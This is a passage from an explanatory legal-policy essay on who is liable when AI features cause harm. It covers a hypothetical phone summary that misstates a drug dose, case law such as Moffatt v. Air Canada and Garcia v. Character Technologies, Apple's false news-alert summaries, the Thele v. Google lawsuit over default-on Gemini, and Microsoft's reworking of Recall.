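The reader can claim for personal injury and the resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost wages. Compensation for pain depends on national law. The Directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data.

An injured person can claim even if someone else owns the phone. If the reader had given the daily dose to an elderly parent in their care, the parent would have the claim. Companies can't claim, so Wolf River could not have used these rules against Google even if its losses had been of a kind they cover.

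A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. The phone maker would argue that anyone starting a dangerous drug ought to read the clinic's message. The reader would answer that the summary appeared where the phone had always shown the clinic's own words. The size of any reduction would depend on the national court and on details such as whether a doctor had explained the weekly dose in person. Other people's mistakes, such as a pharmacist forgetting to write "weekly" on the box, don't reduce what the phone maker owes the reader.

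An injured reader is harder to blame for relying on an AI answer when the feature was on by default. A court could fairly expect more care from someone who switched on a health summary after reading a screen about its limits, because the screen told them what to check. A reader who doesn't know that the text comes from an AI can hardly be at fault for trusting it as if a person had written it.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

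An EU directive requires governments to change their law, and an injured person usually can't rely on it directly against a private company. The deadline is 9 December 2026, and many countries will miss it. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished changing their law. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and the law firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

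Germany has since passed its law, which takes effect on 9 December and covers apps, cloud services and AI systems, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). In November, a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a new act proposed to take effect on 1 January 2027, as Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports.

A reader in Munich could therefore use the new rules in February 2027. A reader in a country that was late in implementing the Directive would have to rely on that country's existing law or seek compensation from its government for the delay. The courts there should interpret the existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

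EU countries aren't supposed to make the rules stricter or more lenient, but some differences remain. Finland doesn't let companies defend themselves by arguing that a defect was undiscoverable. Reed Smith points out that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording to define when proof is too difficult, which could make it easier for an injured reader to win there. The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide whether that wording is allowed.

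### American law on books, software and chatbots

If the reader lived in the United States, state law would apply, and most of it comes from court decisions. The reader would again first have to show that the summary is a product.

The two plaintiffs in Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991) picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, and a federal appeals court rejected their claims. The judges held that product liability law covers physical objects, not the ideas in a book. They worried that strict liability would discourage people from sharing ideas. They also held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, so the negligence claim failed too.

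The court had to address earlier cases that treated pilots' charts as products. It described such charts as highly technical tools, similar to a compass, and said the mushroom book was more like a book about how to use a compass. It added that software might also be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed to produce.

That remark was not necessary to the decision, but it fits the hypothetical well. The health summary gives the reader a single value to use, much as a chart gives a pilot a height, and doesn't teach the reader about methotrexate. The concern about discouraging ideas is also weak here, because nobody was trying to express an idea about the dose. The phone maker's own software wrote the summary, whereas Putnam had neither written nor edited the mushroom book. An AI Overview that discusses several treatments for arthritis would be closer to the book.

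The best-known ruling on AI is Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024, after months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. She sued Character Technologies and Google. On 21 May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

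The distinction between design and content is easier to apply to age checks than to a wrong dose. The phone maker would argue that the reader is objecting to the content of one sentence. The reader would do better to challenge a design decision, such as building a feature that rewrites prescriptions without checking that the dose in the summary matches the dose in the message, which could be quite simple to do. A court might still treat this as a complaint about content, since a summary with the right dose would have hurt nobody.

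Garcia and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review Conway's reasoning in that case. Conway was willing to treat an AI app as a product, but her ruling doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned an app the boy had chosen to use.

The phone maker might also invoke Section 230, which can shield online services from liability for information provided by others. But it would have to show that the clinic provided the dose, even though the clinic never wrote it.

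### Safer designs and better warnings

In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and not using it made the product not reasonably safe. Lawyers call this strict liability, but in practice it is close to asking whether the maker was careless. Courts in some states instead use, or add, a test of whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

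The obvious alternative to an unrequested feature is an opt-in one. But the reader has to show that making the feature opt-in would probably have prevented the injury, and an opt-in summary is just as inaccurate for the people who switch it on. The maker would argue that the injured reader would have switched it on anyway.

The strength of that argument depends on how many customers would have switched the feature on themselves. Suppose that 80% keep the health summary when it is on by default and 53% would have switched it on, a difference equal to the 27-point average that Jachimowicz and colleagues found. Then about two-thirds of the people who had the feature would have had it either way, and the reader can't show from these figures alone that an opt-in setting would probably have helped. If only 20% would have switched it on, three-quarters of the people who had it would not have had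 it under an opt-in setting. These uptake figures are invented, apart from the 27-point gap, but a real maker may have actual figures from testing, and the reader's lawyers should ask for them. The reader's own habits would also be evidence.

A design that never summarises messages about medicines avoids this problem. It would certainly have prevented the injury, whatever the reader would have chosen, and it would cost the maker little, because the phone could just display the clinic's message. The reader should therefore probably lead with this alternative, even though the opt-in argument seems closer to the real grievance.

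The reader could also claim that the maker failed to warn. A warning to check the dose in the original message would be more useful than "Summaries may contain mistakes." The reader would have to show that such a warning would have prevented the injury, although courts in some states presume that people follow adequate warnings. Under the influential Restatement of product liability law, a warning is no substitute for a reasonable design that would have removed the danger.

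A maker that turns a feature on without asking also loses the best chance to warn people about it. Users have to agree to an opt-in feature, and the screen where they do so can explain what not to rely on. Without that screen, the warning usually goes in small type beside text that people are already reading.

The maker might argue that the reader accepted the risk. The traditional defence requires that a person knew of the specific danger and voluntarily went ahead. A reader who didn't know the feature existed did neither. Opting in wouldn't automatically prove acceptance either, because someone can want summaries without knowing that they might misstate a weekly dose as a daily one. Many states now treat this defence as part of a general comparison of each side's fault.

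The fact that an AI feature was on by default helps an injured reader most in arguments about the reader's own conduct. It helps less in proving that the product was defective, because a maker can foresee that patients will rely on a health summary even if they have to switch it on, and a wrong dose is just as dangerous to someone who asked for the summary.

### Losing money instead of getting hurt

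Suppose the summary had given the right dose but the wrong deadline for cancelling an appointment, and the reader had lost a €200 deposit. The software would have made the same sort of mistake, but the Directive would not apply because it doesn't cover "pure economic loss", meaning financial loss that doesn't result from an injury or from damage to property or data. American product liability law generally excludes such loss too.

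This gap will matter more as people let AI systems handle their money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses their AI agents cause, and that the new Directive doesn't change who pays for lost money.

A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault, including some that product liability doesn't cover. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act was enough. The Green politician Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. Product liability already covers exploding chargers, so an AI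 answer that gives a wrong deadline would have been a better example of the gap.

For now, a reader who loses money has to bring a claim under contract law, consumer law or negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. A negligent misrepresentation claim over the airline's chatbot succeeded in Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024).

Jake Moffatt wanted to fly to Toronto after a grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website replied that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after their ticket was issued. The answer linked to a page that contradicted it, and Air Canada refused Moffatt's refund request. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada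 to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer by following the link. The tribunal replied that customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. That reasoning would help somebody who trusted a summary without opening the original message, and it resembles the Munich court's decision on links in AI Overviews.

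The rest of the case is harder to apply to other AI features. A decision by this tribunal doesn't bind other courts. Moffatt was also buying a ticket from Air Canada and asking about its own fares, so it was easy to see why the airline should be responsible for the answer. A phone maker that summarises a clinic's message, or a search engine that summarises the web, is usually describing somebody else's business. Courts are wary of making companies liable for financial losses to an unlimited number of people, and American courts often require that the information was meant to guide a limited group.

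For this kind of claim, not having asked may even count against the reader. When a customer asks a question, the company learns what the customer wants to know and often why, which makes it easier to show that the company took responsibility for the answer. Moffatt had asked about bereavement fares and was about to buy a ticket, while the reader with the cancelled appointment asked the phone maker nothing. The reader's best reply is that the maker volunteered when it chose to rewrite a message addressed to one particular person and to put its own version where that person would see it first.

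A disclaimer is also more likely to defeat this claim than one for physical injury. Hedley Byrne v. Heller (1964) established liability in English law for careless statements that cause financial loss, but the bank that gave the careless advice won because it had given it "without responsibility". The tribunal in Moffatt didn't decide how far a notice on a chatbot would have the same effect, because Air Canada referred to its terms and conditions but never provided the relevant part.

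## Apple's false news alerts

The phone in the overdose example is hypothetical, but Apple already sells phones that summarise messages on the lock screen. In late 2024 and early 2025, these phones showed at least four false news headlines under the names of the BBC and The New York Times. Nobody has reported that a reader was harmed. The publishers had the clearest reason to complain, because their names appeared on claims they never made.

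### How the phone writes a summary

When alerts from a news app pile up on the lock screen, Apple's notification summaries condense them into one line. The line appears under the app's name, and a small icon marks it as a summary. The feature is part of Apple Intelligence, a set of AI tools that Apple (2024) released on 28 October 2024 for its newest iPhones and many iPads and Macs. Apple promoted the summaries as a way to scan "long or stacked notifications" and gave the example of a busy group chat.

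Many of the models behind Apple Intelligence run entirely on the device. In *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, Willison (2024) understands that the summaries come from an Apple model with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A model of that size can fit on a phone, whereas the leading chatbots need data centres.

Running the model on the phone protects privacy but makes mistakes hard to trace. A summary's wording depends on which alerts are waiting on the phone, so two people with the same news app can see different summaries. The publisher doesn't see these summaries, and Apple presumably sees one only if a user reports it. The BBC and The New York Times cases became public through screenshots.

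### Four false headlines

Apple Intelligence launched in the UK on 11 December 2024. That week, its summary of three BBC News alerts began with "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had arrested Mangione over the killing of Brian Thompson, an American health insurance executive, but he had not shot himself. The rest of the summary, about Syria and South Korea, was accurate, which probably made the false part more believable. BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* reproduces the summary but not the original alerts, so it is unclear which words led to the error.

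The cause is easier to see in the other three cases.

| Date | App | What the story was about | What the summary claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2024 | The New York Times | The International Criminal Court had issued an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister | "Netanyahu arrested" |
| 3 January 2025 | BBC | Luke Littler had won his semi-final at the world darts championship | Littler had won the championship |
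| 3 January 2025 | BBC Sport | A Brazilian tennis player | "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" |

The first two summaries exaggerated something that had happened. One left out the word "warrant", which turned a court's decision into an arrest. BBC News' *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* reports that the darts summary appeared before Littler had played the final. He won it that evening, but the summary was false when people read it.

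The Nadal error was different because it confused two people. Silicon UK's *Apple's AI Produces False Headline About Darts Championship* quotes the alert, which kept the other player's nationality but named Nadal, who is Spanish. Google's software made a similar mistake when it confused MacIsaac with another man. Nadal might have had a defamation claim, separate from any claim by the BBC.

The evidence for the Netanyahu summary is weaker than for the BBC ones. Ken Schwencke, a journalist at the investigative website ProPublica, posted a screenshot of it. The BBC could not verify the image, and The New York Times declined to comment.

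News alerts are poor candidates for summary because an editor has already cut the story to a sentence and most of the remaining words matter. A summary saves a few seconds at most, and readers are likely to believe an error because they trust the publisher, so the acceptable error rate is low. It would be higher for forty messages in a group chat, where a summary saves more time and readers can open the original messages with a tap. The actual error rate is unknown. Users can report a bad summary to Apple, but when the BBC wrote about its complaint, Apple had not disclosed how many had done so.

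### From the BBC's complaint to the suspension

The BBC contacted Apple in the week of the Mangione summary "to raise this concern and fix the problem". A BBC spokesperson said audiences had to be able to trust anything "published in our name", including notifications. Apple declined to comment.

On 18 December, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders urged Apple to remove the feature (Reilly, *Apple urged to remove new AI feature after falsely summarizing news reports*, CNN). In a statement quoted by 9to5Mac, the group argued that generative AI was too immature to inform the public reliably and "should not be allowed on the market for such uses". Vincent Berthier, head of the group's technology desk, called the false attribution "a blow to the outlet's credibility".

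In Silicon Republic's *Reporters Without Borders calls for halt to Apple Intelligence news feature*, Berthier also criticised the EU's AI Act for not treating AI systems that generate information as high-risk. A stricter Act would not have directly prevented the BBC's problem, because the UK is outside the EU and Apple did not yet offer Apple Intelligence on iPhones to EU customers.

Apple did not respond publicly until the week after the Littler and Nadal errors, when it told the BBC that Apple Intelligence was in beta, meaning still in testing, and that an update "in the coming weeks" would make clearer when a text was a summary. LBC's *Apple to update AI tools after BBC complaint over inaccurate news alerts* reports that Apple also said using summaries was optional. The promised labels would have shown readers that Apple's software wrote the line about Mangione, but not that it was false.

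On 16 January 2025 Apple stopped summarising alerts from news and entertainment apps in the test version of its next iPhone software, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025). Apple told Silicon Republic that it was "working on improvements" and would bring the summaries back later. It also put the remaining summaries in italics, warned people turning the feature on about errors, and let users switch off summaries for a single app from the lock screen. Apple released the software to the public on 27 January.

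The suspension protected every news publisher, including those that had never complained. Apple kept summarising personal messages and other apps' alerts.

### When Apple Intelligence became default-on

Accounts differ on whether users had chosen these summaries. MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (December 2024) describes them as "enabled by default". Apple claimed they were optional, and a copy of its support page *How to get Apple Intelligence* from the iOS 18.2 period supports this. According to the page, the phone downloads the models only after the user opens Settings and selects "Get Apple Intelligence".

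MacRumors may have meant that summaries came on with everything else once somebody had taken that step. Even this is uncertain, because MacRumors' *iOS 18.1 Beta Now Offers Notification Summaries for All Apps* (2024) describes a test version that asked people during set-up whether to summarise notifications from every app or only some.

With iOS 18.3, Apple withdrew the news summaries but began turning on the rest of Apple Intelligence by default for people who had never asked for it. According to Apple's release notes, quoted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 18.3 automatically enables Apple Intelligence for users, requires opt-out to disable*, Apple Intelligence "will be enabled automatically during iPhone onboarding". Anyone who didn't want it had to find the switch in Settings.

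All four false headlines appeared while Apple Intelligence was opt-in. The people who saw them had agreed to a package that also included writing tools and photo editing, though not to any particular summary, and the BBC had not agreed to any of it.

### The return of news summaries

Apple restored the summaries for news and entertainment apps in iOS 26, which it released on 15 September 2025. When a user first enables them, red text warns of possible errors, and each summary has a footer that reads "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", according to Ryan Christoffel's 9to5Mac article *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*.

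Apple did not explain in detail what it had done to make the summaries more accurate. Christoffel used to notice about one wrong summary a week across all apps, but couldn't recall any in the months since the feature came back. He also found no reports of new controversies, although many more people now owned a phone that could produce the summaries. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it covers only one person's phone and mistakes that somebody publicised.

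It is also unclear how much choice users had. Gadget Hacks' *Apple's notification summaries make a controversial comeback* reports that in the test version, news summaries came on automatically for anyone who turned on Apple Intelligence. The red warning that Christoffel describes suggests that users decided on news summaries separately. Apple had promised in earlier release notes, which MacTrast quotes, that "users who opt-in will see them again", so how much choice users had may have depended on their previous settings.

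*Mandatory Apple Intelligence* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports that iOS 27, released in September 2026, removed the switch for turning off all of Apple Intelligence. Apple's support page now describes the system as "automatically available on eligible devices as part of the operating system". The blogger John Gruber compared asking for such a switch to asking for one that turns off Spotlight, Apple's search tool. Tsai replied that people can turn off Spotlight, and was glad of it. By October a third-party developer was offering a tool to remove the AI models from Macs, much as Los Angeles schools had found their own way to block AI Overviews.

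Users can still turn notification summaries on or off and choose which apps they cover, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27. A reader who distrusts the summaries can therefore go back to the publisher's own words, even without a way to remove Apple Intelligence from the phone.

### What a publisher could claim

The BBC could not edit the summary about Mangione or withdraw it from people's phones. It could send a correction, but the phone might summarise that too. Like other app makers, the BBC has accepted Apple's terms for distributing its app, but nothing made public suggests that it had any contractual say over the summaries. Apple's changes gave readers more information and more settings, but did not let publishers turn off summaries of their alerts.

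No publisher appears to have sued Apple over the summaries, so no court has ruled on such a claim. In the UK, the BBC could have considered at least three legal claims.

One is false attribution, under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which gives people a right not to be named as the author of a literary work they didn't write. The politician Alan Clark relied on this right in Clark v Associated Newspapers (1998), after the Evening Standard printed a spoof diary under his name and photograph. It had named the real writer in the introduction, but the judge held that this was not prominent enough to correct the impression that Clark had written the diary. Apple's small icon gave readers less information than that introduction because it didn't name anyone.

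The BBC would have faced two difficulties that Clark did not. A court might decide that "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" is too short to count as a literary work. It might also decide that the right belongs to individual authors and not to a broadcaster.

Clark also won on passing off, which protects a business or professional reputation against misrepresentation. The claimant has to show goodwill (roughly, the power of a name to attract the public), a misrepresentation, deliberate or not, that is likely to deceive people, and damage to the goodwill. The BBC clearly has goodwill in its name, and many people would have taken the line about Mangione as its reporting. Apple could answer that the alerts did come from the BBC's app, and that Apple's customers had turned the summaries on and so knew who was rewriting them. Damage would have been the hardest part to prove, because someone who trusts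 the BBC slightly less after a false alert doesn't cancel a contract, as Wolf River's customers did.

A trade mark claim looks more difficult. Apple would argue that it displayed the BBC's name only to identify, correctly, the app that had sent the alerts. Google succeeded with a related argument in the Berlin perfume case. The BBC would reply that Apple put the name above a sentence that Apple's software had written. In its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the New York Times similarly claimed that false text attributed to the newspaper harms its trade marks. That case concerns chatbots, so a publisher can bring this kind of claim even when the reader asked for the answer.

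Passing off seems the best fit, because it deals with people being misled about where something comes from. The footer Apple added in 2025, "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", probably protects Apple more than any warning about errors, because readers who see it are less likely to think the BBC chose the words. It would help Apple less against a claim by Nadal, who would be complaining about what the sentence said rather than its source.

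### Why the dispute never reached a court

The suspension came about five weeks after the BBC complained. The publishers in Munich waited almost four months for a narrower result, an order that covers only claims about them. The BBC wanted the errors to stop, and it had little measurable loss to sue for.

The BBC could also report on its own complaint, with a screenshot that anyone could understand. Apple could easily give way, since the phone could display the original alerts instead. But the complaint alone produced no visible change. Apple acted after two more embarrassing errors and a public campaign, which suggests that publicity mattered more than the complaint itself, though Apple never explained its reasons in detail.

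Smaller organisations can't count on the same treatment, and Wolf River didn't get it from Google. A local newspaper might never learn that a phone had garbled its alert, and would have a much smaller audience to tell if it did. Because nobody went to court, publishers have no precedent to cite if the errors return. It also left Apple free to decide when the feature was good enough to bring back.

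### "Optional" and "in beta"

Apple said the summaries were optional. That is a reasonable answer to a reader who had turned them on and could have turned them off, but not to the BBC, because only its readers had that choice. Android Authority took Apple to be telling unhappy customers not to use the feature, which wasn't an option for a publisher. The defence also lasted only about three weeks, until Apple turned on the whole package of AI features by default.

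The beta label is less convincing. It appeared on Apple's support page but not in the October 2024 announcement, in which Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, promised "a new era for iPhone, iPad, and Mac". In December 2024, the summaries themselves carried only an icon. People who try beta software usually accept that it will have faults and agree to report them. Some iPhone owners may have done so, but neither the BBC nor Nadal had volunteered to test anything.

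Petros Iosifidis, a professor of media policy at City University in London, told BBC News he was surprised that Apple had "put their name on such demonstrably half-baked product". The false headline appeared on the lock screen under the BBC's name.

The two defences work best together, because a company can more fairly release unfinished software to people who have chosen to try it. Apple stopped meeting that condition in January 2025, when it began switching Apple Intelligence on automatically. A later copy of *How to get Apple Intelligence*, from the iOS 18.4 period that spring, still describes the system as in beta. Apple's current page uses the beta label for the new version of Siri, its voice assistant, but not for notification summaries, so Apple would find it hard to excuse another false headline by saying the feature was in beta.

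## Consent by default: Gemini in Gmail and Microsoft Recall

In November 2025, Thomas Thele sued Google in a federal court in California, alleging that it had switched on Gemini in people's Gmail, Chat and Meet accounts without asking them. He did not allege that the AI had made any mistakes. Thele v. Google therefore comes much closer than the defamation cases to testing whether a default setting can be unlawful in itself.

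### The switch in Gmail's settings

National Law Review's *SILENT SWITCH?* (2025) summarises the original complaint. Google used to offer Gemini's "smart features" as an opt-in tool, but allegedly turned them on for every Gmail, Chat and Meet account on or around 10 October 2025. Thele says that Google never notified him, and that users who objected had to find the setting and turn it off. The text beside the switch still began "When you turn this setting on, you agree". This wording suits an opt-in feature, but if Google turned the setting on, as Thele alleges, the text describes an agreement that users never made.

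The main claim relies on the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 wiretapping law that forbids recording confidential communications without consent. It allows $5,000 in damages per violation, even if the victim lost no money. Thele wanted to represent every affected Google account holder in the United States. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, list the other claims, including violations of the federal Stored Communications Act, a California law against unauthorised access to computer data, and the state constitution's right to privacy, as well as intrusion on seclusion, which means prying into someone's private affairs in a highly offensive way.

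Google replied publicly on 21 November, after viral posts claimed that it had opted Gmail users into AI training. According to BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models* (2025), the company said that it had not changed anyone's settings, that smart features had existed for many years, and that it didn't use Gmail content to train its Gemini model. The security company Malwarebytes, which had helped spread the claim, corrected its article and admitted contributing to "a perfect storm of misunderstanding".

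Google's denial about training doesn't answer Thele, because software can process an email to summarise it without using it for training. Its denial about settings does contradict him, but there is little public evidence. The technology site ZDNet found the features on in three accounts, two of which it had just created. BGR's writer found them still off in an account where they had long been off, and partly on in another. ZDNet's new accounts suggest that Google does enable the features without consent, although BGR concludes that it doesn't seem to. Those accounts are still consistent with Google's narrower claim that it left existing settings alone.

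Both sides could be partly right, because Google may have left users' settings unchanged while changing what those settings control. The settings for smart features used to cover things like suggested phrases and flight reminders, and they now cover Gemini. A person who was happy to have Gmail finish a sentence has not obviously agreed to let a large language model process the whole inbox. Business customers had a similar experience in January 2025, when Google added Gemini to their plans. 404 Media's *Opting Out of Gmail's Gemini AI Summaries Is a Mess* describes customers' anger at being opted in automatically and the publication's own trouble turning the tools off.

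### Why the first complaint failed

Google asked the court to dismiss the case on 21 January 2026, arguing that the plaintiffs didn't allege that it had accessed their data or that they had suffered any harm (timeline in Law360's *Thele v. Google LLC*). On 7 July Judge Noel Wise agreed. She found that the two plaintiffs had not shown standing, the concrete injury a claimant needs before a federal court will hear the case, so she didn't decide whether leaving a setting on counts as consent.

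The complaint listed the kinds of information that Gemini "could have" gleaned, such as medical and financial details. According to Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends companies in class actions, Wise objected that the complaint did not identify "what – if any – personal data Gemini actually accessed or used". It was not enough to claim that Gemini could be used to track people's data.

In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the Supreme Court had ruled that people need to show concrete harm to sue. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The 1,853 people whose reports it had sent to other businesses could sue over the false label. The other 6,332 could not, because the label had stayed in TransUnion's files. Lower courts have applied similar reasoning to California's wiretapping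 law. Inside Class Actions' *Another Court Dismisses Website Privacy Suit for Lack of Article III Standing* (2026) describes a ruling that a violation of that law doesn't give a person standing without concrete harm.

Gmail users can't see what happens inside Google's servers, but they might have noticed its effects. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) quotes Wise's examples, which include targeted advertisements and personalised suggestions. An unrequested summary above an email would be better evidence, because Gemini can't summarise a message without processing it, and a dated screenshot of one might have supplied the missing fact. Users may have more reason to worry about processing that leaves no visible trace, but asking them for this kind of evidence makes such processing very difficult to challenge.

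Wise also held that the plaintiffs couldn't seek an order against future tracking, since they could "eliminate any risk of future harm by disabling the feature". That is reasonable for these two plaintiffs, but as a general rule it would make it almost impossible to get such an order against a default setting, because anyone who knows enough to sue over a setting also knows enough to turn it off. People who don't know about the setting stay exposed and don't sue. The reasoning applies less well when users can't turn a feature off. Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026) announced a suit on 1 December in which parents and students allege this about AI in Google's education products.

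The judge gave the plaintiffs 21 days to amend their complaint. MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported a new version on 18 August, in which the plaintiffs accuse Google of scanning private emails, messages and video chats and of presenting a default-on feature as opt-in. There seems to have been no ruling on it and no appeal by early December 2026.

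### What a tool could do and what it did

Other judges have let people sue partly because of what an AI tool could do. In Ambriz v. Google (February 2025), the claimants had phoned companies that used Google's AI to transcribe and analyse calls. The court held that Google's ability to train its models on those calls was enough for a claim under the wiretapping law, whether or not it had done so. In *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, Aiello argues that this ruling is incompatible with Popa v. Microsoft, in which an appeals court held six months later that routine website tracking caused no concrete harm. Aiello expects that the appeals court will have to choose between the two.

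The conflict may be smaller than that. A company may generally record its own calls with a tool that works like a tape recorder, but it may not let an outsider secretly listen in. The judge in Ambriz looked at Google's capabilities to decide whether it was an outsider. The callers alleged that Google's software had processed their conversations, and only the later use for training was hypothetical. Wise read the complaint in Thele as leaving it uncertain whether Gemini had processed any of the plaintiffs' messages.

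Two rulings that Farley and Saladrigas discuss fit this reading. In Valencia v. Invoca (November 2025), a court adopted the "mere capability" test in a case against a company whose AI analysed customer calls. The claimant also alleged that the company actually used the data. In Lisota v. Heartland Dental (January 2026), a woman complained that an AI phone service had secretly transcribed calls to dental clinics. The court found that she had standing because secret listening closely resembles intrusion on seclusion. But she lost because federal wiretapping law exempts what a communications provider does in the ordinary course of its business, and the court considered AI analysis essential to what this provider sold.

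That exemption favours companies that bundle AI into a communications service, because the more thoroughly they build it in, the easier it is to argue that the AI is part of the service. California's law has no identical exemption, and Farley and Saladrigas expect claimants to prefer states with their own wiretapping laws. The Stored Communications Act is also unlikely to help Thele, because it exempts access that the service provider has authorised, and the provider here is Google.

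Even the California claim has a weakness separate from standing. In a 2013 Gmail case, Judge Lucy Koh dismissed a claim under the same section on confidential communications, reasoning that email senders know the recipient will have a written record. Thele's claim may therefore be stronger for video calls on Meet than for Gmail.

If the new complaint survives these objections, the court may finally have to consider consent. Google can't assume it will win that argument early. *Chrome Users Allowed To Pursue Federal Wiretap Act, Privacy Claims Against Google* (Mealey's, 2026) reports a June ruling that let several claims over Chrome's data collection go ahead, partly because Google had not yet shown that users had consented.

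### The same switch in Europe and Japan

Google already turns Gmail's smart features off by default in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Japan, so it would struggle to argue that doing the same in the United States is impractical.

In the European Economic Area, the rule behind the setting comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK has kept nearly the same text. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the person must express it by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under an introductory recital, silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity don't count as consent.

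In Planet49 (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a box the user has to untick doesn't produce valid consent. A German company had run an online lottery in 2013 whose entry form had a pre-ticked box allowing a tracking service to place cookies on the player's computer, and Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued. The court reasoned that nobody can tell whether a person who left the box ticked had agreed, or had even noticed it. Research on defaults gives the same reason for not inferring much from a setting that people leave unchanged.

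A Gmail setting that starts on is hard to distinguish from that box. If Google switched on smart features for a new account in Munich and argued that the user had consented, that argument would almost certainly fail. Google might still be able to process the emails on another legal basis, since consent is only one of six in the GDPR. A company can process data that it needs to perform a contract with the user, as an email provider does when it delivers a message. It can also process data when that is necessary for legitimate interests, such as filtering spam, unless the interests of the person whose data it is outweigh them.

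Google relies on consent to provide smart features, but once a user has turned them on, it relies on legitimate interests to process the user's content to improve them. Switching the features off stops both kinds of processing, but Google says that what it has learned "may persist" after the user turns the setting off or deletes the data. Google may therefore retain what it learned from a European who freely chose to try Gemini for only a week.

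Google would have taken a risk by relying on legitimate interests for everything and leaving the features on. In Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt (2023), the Court of Justice took a narrow view of what a service needs for its contract with users, and doubted that personalised content was necessary for a social network. Gmail also works without summaries. Inboxes also contain medical letters and messages about religion or politics, and the GDPR protects such information more strictly, often by requiring explicit consent. The ePrivacy Directive, a separate EU law on electronic communications, restricts access to the content of messages.

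The GDPR can't explain the whole list of countries. Swiss law usually lets companies process ordinary personal data without consent, and Japan has its own rules. Google's notice about legal bases covers Switzerland but not Japan, and the company doesn't explain why it treats Japanese users the same way. Japan's strict protection for the secrecy of communications is one possible reason.

### How Recall became opt-in

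Americans have also received an opt-in version of an AI feature without any law requiring it. On 20 May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall for a new range of Windows laptops called Copilot+ PCs. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds and uses AI to make the screenshots searchable, so users can find a recipe or chat message they only vaguely remember. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default when the laptops went on sale on 18 June. Buyers who wanted to turn it off during set-up could only tick a box to open the settings afterwards.

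Microsoft stressed that the screenshots stayed on the laptop and that it couldn't see them, but this didn't protect users from other people who might get into the laptop. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who had worked at Microsoft, examined an early version and found that Recall kept the text from the screenshots in a database that other software could easily read while the user was logged in. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a free tool called TotalRecall that copied the data and searched it. A thief who got a malicious program onto the laptop could have taken a record of months of the user's activity at once, and an abusive partner who knew the password could have scrolled through it.

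On 7 June, 18 days after the announcement, Microsoft said that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. Six days later it removed Recall from the launch. Testers got a reworked version in November 2024, and Microsoft began releasing it to the public in April 2025, with the European Economic Area to follow later.

| | As announced in May 2024 | As released in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | On | Off until the user turns it on |
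| Opening the screenshots | Logging in to Windows was enough | The user also confirms their identity, for example by face or fingerprint |
| Protection from other software | Weak once the user had logged in | Separate encryption, with the keys in a protected part of the computer |
| Passwords and card numbers | Recall didn't hide them | A filter tries to leave them out |
| Getting rid of it | The user could switch it off | The user can also uninstall it |

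No court or regulator had ordered these changes, although Britain's data protection authority had asked Microsoft questions within days of the announcement. Microsoft attributed the changes to feedback. The timing probably also made Recall, which researchers could break into with a free tool, harder to defend. In early May the chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told staff to put security ahead of new features, after a US government review blamed the company for failures that let hackers read officials' email. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to Congress about those failures on 13 June, the day the company postponed Recall.

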